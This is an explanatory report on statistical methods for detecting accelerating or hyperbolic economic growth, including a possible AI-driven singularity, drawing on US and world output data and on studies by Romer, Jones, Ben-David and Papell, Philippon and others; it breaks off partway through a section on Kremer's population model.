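# Statistical tests for whether the US economy is approaching explosive growth

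## What a singularity would look like in economic data

In an economic singularity, an economy's growth rate keeps rising, so that output would reach extreme levels within decades or even years. The term comes from mathematics, where a quantity that becomes infinite at a point has a singularity there. Computer scientists began using it to discuss technology, often citing the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Most economists have been more cautious, because rich economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for a long time. Output per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

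In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus dated the singularity to the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar threshold, defining "explosive growth" as ten times the rate typical of today's most advanced economies.

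Statistical tests are most useful early, when growth has begun to speed up but is still within its ordinary range, because growth of 20% would be obvious without them.

### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, whether that rate is high or low. An economy that grows by 1% every year is growing exponentially. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives the example of a virus whose cases double every week, which is also exponential growth because the rate stays at 100% a week. On a log scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. If the percentage rate rises, growth is accelerating and the line bends upward.

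Hyperbolic growth is a form of accelerating growth in which the rate depends on the size of the economy:

g = s·y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant that sets the overall speed. The scale exponent B governs how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is zero, the growth rate does not depend on output, so growth is exponential. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, since 2^0.55 is roughly 1.46.

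The growth rate is the yearly change in output divided by output, so the equation also reads dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Its solution, for an economy that starts at output y₀, is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

As time passes, the bracket shrinks toward zero. Because the exponent outside it is negative, output goes to infinity at a finite date, t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). The starting growth rate g₀ equals s·y₀^B, so that date is 1/(B·g₀) years from the start. At any later moment, the growth rate is 1/(B × years remaining), so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

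Accelerating growth need not have an end date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A), in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. The quantity grows as a double exponential, which eventually exceeds any exponential curve but remains finite at every date. Growth has an end date only if all future doubling times add up to a finite number. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 0.55, they do, because each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. In Ord's example the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call unlimited acceleration without an end date a "Type I" growth explosion and acceleration with an end date "Type II". Both count as a singularity in the sense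 used here, and they can look similar in their early years.

### A worked example

The table compares steady growth of 3% a year with the path of an economy that starts at the same rate but has a B of 0.55, Roodman's estimate from world output since 10,000 BCE. Both paths start at 100 and use continuous compounding.

| Year | Growth rate when accelerating | Output when accelerating | Output at constant 3% | Gap |
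|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 139 | 135 | 3% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 207 | 182 | 14% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 346 | 246 | 41% |
| 40 | 8.8% | 711 | 332 | 114% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 2,378 | 448 | 431% |

The end date is about 61 years away. Growth passes Nordhaus's 20% threshold midway through year 52, with about nine years left. Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first year the growth rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, and after a decade output is less than 3% above the constant-growth path, a gap that a severe recession could hide.

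### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects the modeled quantity to become infinite. Researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before the end date. Exponential models have the same weakness, since a population that grows exponentially at first may later run short of food or space and level off. Both kinds of model can still fit the early data well, and a hyperbola could describe a very large rise in output before some limit takes hold.

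Roodman identifies three omissions in the simple equation that would matter more as growth sped up. The equation treats investment and invention as a continuous flow whose effects spread instantly, which may be a fair approximation at 1% growth a year but a poor one at 1% an hour. It holds fixed how people divide output between consumption and investment, although they would surely respond to such upheaval. It also ignores the physical limit on usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When Roodman added a natural resource that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy accelerated, exhausted the resource and collapsed.

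In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had already been slowing for decades. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. So the 61 years in the worked example are best read as a summary of today's growth rate and the strength of the feedback, and the projected date moves if either changes.

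### Why AI might cause acceleration

Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, that labor is the bottleneck because firms can build more machines but not more workers. Each extra machine adds less output than the last when there are too few people to work with them. AI would remove the bottleneck if it let machines replace people readily enough. Machines could then produce more machines, and output would grow with their number. If their quality stayed fixed, output would grow exponentially, though probably much faster than it does today. If the machines also kept improving, each generation could produce the next more quickly, and the growth rate would rise.

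Automated research could strengthen the loop. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more computers, and the computers do more research. But ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate that implies automating research alone would fall well short of sustaining even exponential growth if the population stayed constant. Acceleration is more likely if AI also automates production, or if research runs into diminishing returns more slowly, as seems to have happened in software and computer chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years.

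That result depends on whether bottlenecks slow the feedback loop. Aghion and colleagues point out that if an essential task is hard to improve, it will hold back the whole economy however good machines become at other tasks. They note that computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* develops another objection, that research may be hard to divide among millions of automated researchers. Acceleration is therefore possible in theory, but its likelihood depends on disputed numbers.

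### Five explanations for the same good decade

Suppose US growth picks up. Continuing acceleration is one explanation among several, and a useful test has to separate it from its rivals.

| Hypothesis | Level of output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | Follows a straight line on a log scale, with random departures | Fluctuates around a fixed average |
| Business-cycle boom | Rises above its trend, then returns to it | Above average for a time, then below |
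| One-time rise in the level | Moves up to a higher line parallel to the old one | Above average during the move, then back to the old rate |
| One-time step in growth | Follows a steeper straight line | Moves to a higher rate and stays there |
| Continuing acceleration | Bends upward even on a log scale | Keeps rising |

A new technology could easily produce the one-time rise in the level. If AI made every worker 10% more productive and firms took ten years to adopt it, annual growth would be about one percentage point higher for that decade. Then the extra growth would stop, but the country would remain richer. A step in growth is a larger change. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

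In the worked example, these explanations can look alike after ten years. Acceleration has by then put output 2.8% above the old path, but a permanent step from 3% to 3.28% growth would have done the same. So would a one-time gain of 2.8% spread over the decade, or a boom that put output 2.8% above trend in year ten. Over the next 20 years, the accelerating economy grows by an average of 4.6% a year. Growth stays at 3.28% after the permanent step and returns to 3% after the one-time gain. After the boom, growth must fall below 3% for a while to bring output back to its trend.

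A rise in productivity growth is weak evidence of a singularity by itself. Nordhaus accepted that although acceleration implies rising productivity growth, such a rise can have other causes.

### The US data

Economists look for these patterns in four main series. The broadest is real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the country produces. But real GDP also grows when the population does. By Roodman's figures, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so total GDP growth can slow while people keep getting richer at the same pace. GDP per person removes the effect of population growth.

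Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of the hours of all workers, including the self-employed. Labor productivity can rise because workers have better technology or because they have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the technology. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the part explained by growth in measured labor and capital, so it also includes any errors in measuring output, labor or capital.

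Recent figures are strong by the standards of the past two decades but far below 20%. Labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Those two averages are consistent with a one-time step, a temporary gain or the start of an acceleration.

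The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later the bureau raised it to 4.3%, as reported in The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Both numbers are annualized from a single quarter, but the 0.9-point revision still exceeds the entire rise in the growth rate over the first ten years of the worked example. New data on software prices were the main reason for the upward revision to investment, which complicates the search for AI's effects. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 while leaving output unchanged. Mainly because of this, measured productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

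### The vocabulary of the tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the analyst keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. In tests for explosive growth, the null is usually constant growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two such hypotheses about research. The null is that new ideas arrive at a constant rate, and the alternative is that each new idea raises that rate by a fixed factor.

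The analyst then calculates the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null were true. If that probability is below a threshold chosen in advance, commonly 5%, the result is statistically significant and the analyst rejects the null. The threshold is also the false alarm rate, which is how often the test signals a change when none has happened. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged economy should expect one false alarm.

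Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose that annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, that each year's deviation is independent of the last, and that the analyst knows the old average was 3%. A simple test for a rise in average growth, run at the 5% level, would then detect the worked example's acceleration only about 11% of the time after ten years, but about 93% of the time after 30 years. A negative result from the first decade would therefore be very weak evidence against acceleration. A positive result would not be enough to establish acceleration, because a one-time step in growth can raise the average just as much.

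A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series at some date. A one-time gain in output is a break in the level, and a one-time rise in the growth rate is a break in the slope. Continuing acceleration has no single date of change, but a method that fits two straight lines to a smooth upward curve may well show a break somewhere in the middle.

How long shocks last also matters. Suppose a recession pushes output 2% below its trend. If output later returns to that trend, the shock was temporary. If the series has a unit root, the shock never fades, and the best forecast for every future year stays 2% lower. Such a series wanders, and a run of positive shocks can look like a new trend. In a simple model, each period's value equals the previous value times a number ρ, plus a random shock. Shocks fade when ρ is between zero and one, and they persist in full when it equals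 one. When ρ is above one, the series has an explosive root, and deviations grow by a constant factor each period. But some papers, such as *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026), use "explosive" for growth at a steady percentage rate.

A regime is a state of the economy that lasts for some time and has its own typical behavior, such as high or low trend growth. Economists cannot observe regimes directly, so they use a regime-switching model to estimate, from growth data, the probability that the economy is in each regime and the probability that it moves from one to another. A model with only two regimes, each with a fixed growth rate, can represent a move to faster growth but not a growth rate that keeps rising.

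## Trend and break tests on long US series

The most direct check for acceleration is to compare US economic growth now with growth in the nineteenth century. Between 1986 and 1995, three studies of US output per person reached different conclusions. One found that growth had risen since 1800, another that it had stepped up after 1929, and the third that it had barely changed since 1880. All three relied on figures compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison, so most of the disagreement comes from how the economists used the data.

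### Romer's rank test

In the standard growth theory of the early 1980s, each extra machine per worker added less output than the one before, so growth could not speed up on its own. Knowledge might work differently, because firms cannot keep all their discoveries secret, so one firm's research raises the output of others, and additional knowledge may become more valuable as the stock grows. In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, Romer (1986) used this idea to build a model in which growth can speed up over time, then looked for that pattern in historical data.

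Romer began with the countries that had the highest output per hour in each era. Productivity in the Netherlands was roughly flat from 1700 to 1785. Britain then took the lead, and its productivity grew by 0.5% a year until 1820 and 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1890. The United States followed with 2.3% a year from 1890 to 1979. Growth in US output per person also rose over most of the period:

| Period | Average growth of US output per person |
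|---|---|
| 1800–1840 | 0.58% |
| 1840–1880 | 1.44% |
| 1880–1920 | 1.78% |
| 1920–1960 | 1.68% |
| 1960–1978 | 2.47% |

Five averages are too few for a convincing test, so Romer also measured growth decade by decade and applied a rank test. The test compares every pair of decades and counts how often the later one grew faster. Suppose growth in five successive decades was 1.0%, 1.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 1.8%.

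| Decade | Growth | Later decades with faster growth | Later decades with slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8% | – | – |

The later decade grew faster in 8 of the 10 pairs, so the statistic, which Romer calls π, is 0.8. If growth had no trend, every ordering of the five rates would be equally likely. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 have at least eight rising pairs, so the probability of a π of 0.8 or higher is about 12%. With only five observations, a series can therefore appear to rise without the trend being significant at the 5% level.

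The US series has 15 observations, which form 105 pairs. Fourteen of the observations each cover a decade, and the other is an average for 1800–1839, because Maddison had no figures for the years in between. The later period grew faster in 68% of the pairs, and a result at least that high would occur only 3% of the time if there were no trend. Romer ran the same test on ten other countries. The test rejected the null hypothesis that growth was flat or falling in eight of the eleven countries at the lenient 10% level, and in five, including the United States, at the 5% level.

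The rank test ignores the size of each change, so a single very good decade cannot dominate the result. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-time step. If growth had stayed at one level for seven periods and at a clearly higher level for the next eight, π would average about 0.77, higher than the actual US figure.

Continued acceleration in Romer's model would not lead to a singularity either. The model assumes that research has diminishing returns, which limits how fast knowledge can grow, however much people invest in it. Growth in output per person may keep rising, but only up to a ceiling.

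### The unit-root debate

A more precise comparison would fit one line to the log of output in the early years and another to the later years, and test whether the slopes differ. But the right threshold for this test depends on whether output has a unit root. If it does, lines fitted to different periods will often have different slopes even if average growth never changed.

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, trace the debate over US output back to 1982, when Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found that they could not reject a unit root in most long US series. In 1989 Pierre Perron argued from the same data that only two events had permanent effects, the crash of 1929 and the oil price shock of 1973. When Perron allowed for one break, most of the series appeared to return to their trends. A test that fits a single straight line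 can miss this, because the lasting effect of the break looks like evidence that ordinary shocks also last.

Perron had assumed that the break date was known. Lawrence Christiano objected that this made the evidence look stronger than it was, since an economist who has already seen the data can pick the most dramatic year. After correcting for this, Christiano found little evidence that postwar US output returned to a broken trend. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews designed a test that searches for the break date and raises the threshold for significance to allow for the search.

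### Finding a break without knowing its date

Ben-David and Papell applied the Zivot–Andrews test to 16 countries, with up to 130 years of data ending in 1989. For each possible break year, they estimated this equation:

Δy_t = μ + θ·DU_t + β·t + γ·DT_t + α·y_(t−1) + lagged changes in y + random shock

Here y is the log of output, so Δy is its growth rate. DU is zero up to the break year and one afterward, which lets the level of the trend change. DT is zero up to the break year and t afterward, which lets the slope change. The lagged changes account for short-run momentum. The coefficient α measures how strongly output moves back toward its trend. It equals ρ − 1 in the notation of the previous section, so zero means a unit root and a negative value means shocks fade.

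The test tries about 100 break years and selects the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root, measured by the t-statistic on α (the estimate divided by its standard error). The best of that many results will often look strong by chance, so when both the level and the slope can change, the statistic must exceed 5.08 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. For US output per person, it was 5.95 in absolute value, with the break in 1929.

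If shocks fade, growth settles at −β/α before the break and at −(β + γ)/α after it. For US output per person, the estimates were:

- before 1929: 0.0090 / 0.54 = 1.67% a year
- after 1929: (0.0090 + 0.0023) / 0.54 = 2.09% a year

Total US output also broke in 1929, but only its level fell. Its trend growth was 3.5% a year on both sides.

Most other countries changed far more. The break fell in or soon after the Second World War for Japan and most of continental Europe, and around the First World War for Britain, Finland and Sweden. Trend growth in French output per person rose from 1.2% to 3.7% a year. Some of this increase was recovery, since a country that has lost much of its capital can grow quickly while it rebuilds. To remove that effect, Ben-David and Papell left out the years before each country regained its old trend line. The countries that had such a recovery period still grew,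 on average, about 2.3 times as fast as their old trends implied.

The United States was an exception. After its recovery ended around 1940, output per person grew by 1.90% a year, compared with 1.69% on its earlier path. Ben-David and Papell concluded that the United States and Canada had returned to their earlier paths in both level and growth.

They also tested whether growth rates themselves had a unit root, which would let them drift permanently upward or downward. The test rejected a unit root for all 16 countries. This result is weaker evidence against slow acceleration, because growth can rise by a few hundredths of a percentage point a year while individual years swing several points up or down. The break test could also register a gradual upward bend as a single break.

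### Jones's forecast from 1929

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones used a simpler method, which he credited to David Weil and Lawrence Summers. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the log of US output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. Despite the Depression, the Second World War and the spread of electricity, cars and computers, the forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987.

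Jones then ran four formal tests on annual growth between 1880 and 1987:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in the growth rate | A rise of 0.013 percentage points per decade, with a t-statistic of 0.10 |
| Unit root in the growth rate | Rejected, with a t-statistic of −7.98 against a 1% threshold of about −3.5 |
| One shift in average growth at an unknown date | Most likely in 1933, but the statistic of 2.14 is far below 6.17, the threshold at the 15% level |
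| Average growth in 1880–1929 against 1950–1987 | A rise of 0.10 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 0.11 |

None of these tests detected a lasting rise in growth, but their estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the trend, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade. At the top of that range, the growth rate would have risen by three percentage points over the whole period. The interval for the difference between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so the growth rate could have doubled without the test detecting it.

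The accuracy of the 1929 forecast suggests that US output tends to return to its trend, although luck remains a possible explanation. Jones's standard errors imply that annual growth varied around its average by roughly four percentage points. If the effects of those variations on output had never faded, they would have accumulated, and a forecast 58 years ahead would typically have missed by about 30% (4 × √58) even with the right average growth rate. It would have come within 5% only about one time in eight.

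The record since 1880 is also long enough to rule out very strong feedback within the United States. If US output per person had been growing by 1.8% a year in 1880 and had then followed a hyperbola with a scale exponent B of 0.55, as in the worked example, it would have reached infinity around 1981. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from total world output and need not apply to one country's output per person.

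### More researchers without faster growth

Jones wanted to test theories in which a permanent increase in some input raises growth permanently. In several models from the early 1990s, including a later one by Romer, that input is research:

growth rate of technology = δ × number of researchers

This is a strong scale effect, because a country with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. The equation implies that technology should have been advancing about five times as fast by the end of that period as at the start, but TFP growth showed no upward trend. Research effort also rose in France, Germany and Japan without raising TFP growth, so Jones doubted that counting researchers across several countries would make the models fit the data.

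Jones proposed a weaker relationship:

growth rate of technology = δ × number of researchers × A^(φ − 1)

A is the level of technology, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries. When φ is one, the model reduces to the earlier ones. When φ is below one, each percentage gain in technology takes more researchers as technology advances. If φ is 0.5, for example, a fourfold improvement in technology doubles the number of researchers needed to maintain the same growth rate.

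Growth then settles in the long run at n / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With φ at 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, technology grows by 2% a year. So a steady rise in the number of researchers is compatible with steady growth. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers would have to grow at an increasing rate, as it might if machines could do research, or φ would have to be higher than Jones's argument implies.

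Jones found a similar result for investment. US spending on business equipment rose from 4.4% of GDP in the early 1950s to 7.2% in the late 1980s. One family of models implies that such an increase permanently raises growth. In Jones's estimates for 15 rich countries, the effect on growth disappeared within eight to ten years, and output per person ended up about 1% higher for each extra percentage point of GDP invested. An investment boom can therefore produce several years of faster growth without starting an acceleration.

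Jones acknowledged a gap in the argument. Growth could have stayed level because something else was pulling it down while research pushed it up. Jones thought this would require an implausible coincidence, especially since research effort had grown exponentially. But growth can be steady even when the forces behind it are not. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that rising education and research intensity had left the US economy far from its long-run path, even though its growth rate had been stable.

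Economists still disagree about why more research has not brought faster growth. Many models assume that as an economy grows, its researchers spread out over more products, so each product improves no faster than before. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) points out that governments could then accelerate growth by limiting variety. Under standard assumptions, a permanent return to the variety of the early modern period would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in living standards. The paper concludes from this odd result that growing variety cannot be the main explanation. Severely diminishing returns to research would avoid the problem, but the paper considers the evidence for them questionable. The lack of acceleration is therefore better established than any explanation for it, and without an agreed explanation it is hard to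 judge how long it will last.

### Why the same data gave different answers

The results look less contradictory when they stand next to each other. All the figures below are annual growth in US output per person.

| Comparison | Earlier growth | Later growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer: 1800–1840 and 1960–1978 | 0.58% | 2.47% | +1.89 |
| Ben-David and Papell: trends before and after 1929 | 1.67% | 2.09% | +0.42 |
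| Ben-David and Papell: old trend and actual growth after the recovery | 1.69% | 1.90% | +0.21 |
| Jones: 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 | 1.81% | 1.91% | +0.10 |
| Jones: 1880–1929 and 1929–1987 | 1.81% | 1.75% | −0.06 |

The choice of start date affects the results most. Romer's result depends on the slow growth of 1800–1839, which enters the rank test as a single observation. Without it, π falls from 0.68 to 0.63, and the probability of a π at least that high if there were no trend (the p-value) rises from 3% to 11%. If the series starts in 1870, π is 0.56 and the p-value is 29%. Romer reported these figures and noted that economists who studied only the years since 1870 tended to find constant growth. A rise in growth in the mid-nineteenth century, followed by rough stability, would fit both his result and Jones's.

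The Depression and the war account for much of the remaining difference. Ben-David and Papell's later period begins with output far below its trend, so the recovery raises measured growth. Leaving out the recovery halves the increase. Jones's comparison of 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 excludes both the collapse and the recovery, while his comparison from 1929 includes both and starts near a peak. Every change since 1880 in the table is small compared with the uncertainty Jones reported.

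Averaging can also create or hide a trend. Romer's last average covers only 18 years, most of them in the fast-growing period before 1973. Moses Abramovitz smoothed US data with moving averages and found that growth in both total output and output per person had slowed between 1870 and 1953. Long averages remove business cycles but leave few observations, so the result can depend on where the periods begin and end.

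Growth in output per person can rise without a rise in the growth of total output. Ben-David and Papell found no change in the growth rate of total US output, because slower population growth offset the faster growth per person. This matters for tests of a singularity because the hyperbolic equation makes growth depend on the size of the whole economy, and total US growth did not rise as the economy became many times larger. Output per person is the better measure of whether productivity improved faster, but a rise in its growth rate does not establish that a larger economy grows faster because of its size.

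### Later tests of steady growth

David Papell returned to the question with Ruxandra Prodan in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (2014), which used about 140 years of data to sort countries into three groups. Some had followed one straight line on a log scale, some had shifted to a parallel line, and others had changed both their level and their growth rate. Only the United States and Canada fitted a single line. Three other rich countries had moved to a parallel line, while seven rich countries and four Asian ones had changed their growth rates. On this evidence, the US slope break of 1929 was temporary, as Jones's forecast suggested.

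Whether shocks to US output fade is less settled. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, identified a flaw in the Zivot–Andrews test that Ben-David and Papell had used. The test allows for a break under the alternative hypothesis, that output returns to its trend, but not under the null hypothesis, that output has a unit root. If a series has both a unit root and a break, neither hypothesis describes it, and the test may reject the unit root simply because only the alternative includes a break.

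Kejriwal and Lopez first looked for breaks, using methods that work whether or not shocks fade, and only then tested for a unit root, allowing the same breaks under both the null and the alternative hypothesis. They applied this procedure to output per person in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2006 and, unlike most earlier studies, found no evidence against a unit root. They allowed at most two breaks because a series with a unit root in effect breaks every year, so allowing more would not settle whether the series has one.

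Whether shocks to US output are permanent affects how to interpret a run of fast growth. If output reliably returns to its trend, 20 years of output well above the old trend line would be strong evidence that the trend had changed. But if shocks are permanent, a single decade of favorable shocks could produce the same record.

### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

All these tests take exponential growth as the baseline. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argued that TFP instead increases by a constant amount each year. With US TFP set to 1 in 1947, the annual increase has been about 0.0245. That was 2.45% growth at first, but the percentage falls as TFP rises, and it halves when TFP doubles after about 40 years. Constant annual increases would then explain the slowdown in TFP growth since the 1970s, which has puzzled many economists.

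Philippon fitted an additive and an exponential model to data for 1947–1983 and used them to forecast TFP for 1984–2019. The additive forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential one rose far above it. Both models had fitted the years before 1984 about equally well, so their past fit was little help in choosing between them. In repeated forecasts since 1890, the exponential model's typical error was about 25% larger than the additive model's at ten years and over 40% larger at 20 years.

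Living standards can still rise by increasing amounts under additive growth. Better technology raises the return on new equipment, so firms invest more, which raises output per hour further. With Philippon's parameter values, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. But the percentage growth rate falls toward zero, so output per hour flattens out on a log scale. Assuming a constant population, Philippon's exponential model projects that GDP will double from 2020 to 2060, while his additive model projects a 59% rise.

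The strongest test so far is in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), by Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon. The paper compares two models of TFP using US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942–1946. TFP rises by a certain amount each year in one model and by a certain percentage in the other, and both the amount and the percentage can drift over time. Each year, the models produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years later, and a model scores well if it gave a high probability to what then happened.

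The economists started with a 90% weight on the exponential model and updated the weights as the scores accumulated. Because neither model is exactly right, they made the weights respond slowly. The weight on the additive model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then rose to nearly 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The shift took that long partly because TFP growth was slow before the First World War, and at low growth rates a straight line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. Growth also sped up in the 1930s, which neither model predicted.

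A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that the additive model does better on recent data mainly because of its assumptions about errors, and that exponential curves do better over longer periods. The assumptions do differ, since under the exponential model random changes should grow with TFP, whereas under the additive model they should stay the same size, as they roughly did in the US data. But Jones and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they let the size of the shocks change over time in both models. They also compared single-number forecasts, which do not depend on how uncertain each model is, and the additive model's mean squared error was less than half the exponential model's.

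The result does not rule out acceleration. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Jones and colleagues describe US TFP growth as "conditionally additive", meaning that the expected increase does not depend on the current level of TFP, but its size can change. It did change around the 1930s, when the annual increase more than tripled, from about 0.02 to 0.07 with TFP set to 1 in 1890. Using British data for earlier centuries, Philippon found two more such jumps, in the late 1600s and around 1830, and linked the later jumps to major technologies such as electricity. If that pattern holds, AI could cause another jump, and an additive forecast made beforehand would miss it.

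The choice of baseline also changes how recent growth looks. If growth is additive, Philippon's postwar figures imply that TFP should now be growing by about 0.8% a year and output per hour by about 1.2%. Labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which would be a marked pickup from the additive baseline but ordinary if the baseline is steady growth of 2% a year. The comparison with the 1.2% is rough, because the nonfarm business series covers a narrower part of the economy than the series behind that figure.

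## Accelerating curves fitted to world history

The US growth rate has changed little since 1880, but the world's has risen enormously since prehistoric times. The table uses Roodman's estimates of gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output, in 1990 dollars.

| Period | GWP at the start | Average growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | $1.6 billion | 0.04% | 1,780 years |
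| 1–1500 | $78 billion | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500–1820 | $274 billion | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | $741 billion | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | $2.8 trillion | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | $5.3 trillion | 4.8% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | $16.0 trillion | 3.3% | 21 years |

Growth rose from each period to the next until 1973 and has been lower since. A smooth curve that follows the whole record bends steeply upward, and a hyperbolic one typically reaches infinity within this century. Researchers have fitted such curves since 1960, first to population and later to output.

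### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the fact that exponential growth requires no interaction between people. If two groups each grow by 1% a year, the two together also grow by 1%. In reality, people compete for food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The paper therefore lets the growth rate depend on the size of the population.

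"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958. In the equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to population raised to some exponent. The best exponent was about 1, which means that the growth rate was proportional to population itself, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026.

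Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But it was already growing much more slowly than the curve. When the exponent is 1, the curve's growth rate equals one divided by the years remaining, which was about 3% in 1994. The actual rate was 1.5% and had been falling since the late 1960s. Population had built up a lead before that decline, and slower growth took decades to erase it. By 2019 there were 7.6 billion people, while the curve required about 24 billion.

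### The reciprocal plot

A quick way to look for hyperbolic growth is to plot one divided by the quantity. If B is 1, this reciprocal falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the end date. Under exponential growth, it falls by a constant percentage each year, so the curve flattens and never reaches zero.

The table applies the method to the dates when world population passed each billion, taken from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last column extends a straight line through each point and the one before it.

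| Year | Population (billions) | Reciprocal | Fall per decade since the previous row | Line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 1927 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.041 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.051 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 2059 |

In 1960 the line gave an end date of 2026, the year von Foerster and his colleagues predicted. After 1974 the reciprocal fell more slowly and the end date moved later, as happens when growth stops accelerating.

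Nielsen (2017) claims that reciprocals identify hyperbolic growth uniquely, but 1/y falls in a straight line only if B equals 1. For any other value, y^(−B) falls in a straight line instead. With a B of 0.55, 1/y flattens as it nears zero, and by eye the growth could be mistaken for exponential.

The plot also hides recent changes when the series is long. World output grew almost fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019, but on a reciprocal plot that starts in the year 1, those seven decades take up only about 1.4% of the height, while the uncertain ancient figures take up most of the graph. The line would look much the same whether growth had accelerated or slowed since 1950.

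### Smooth acceleration or separate growth modes

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the population curve. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, so better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. A larger population had more inventors, and their inventions made further population growth possible.

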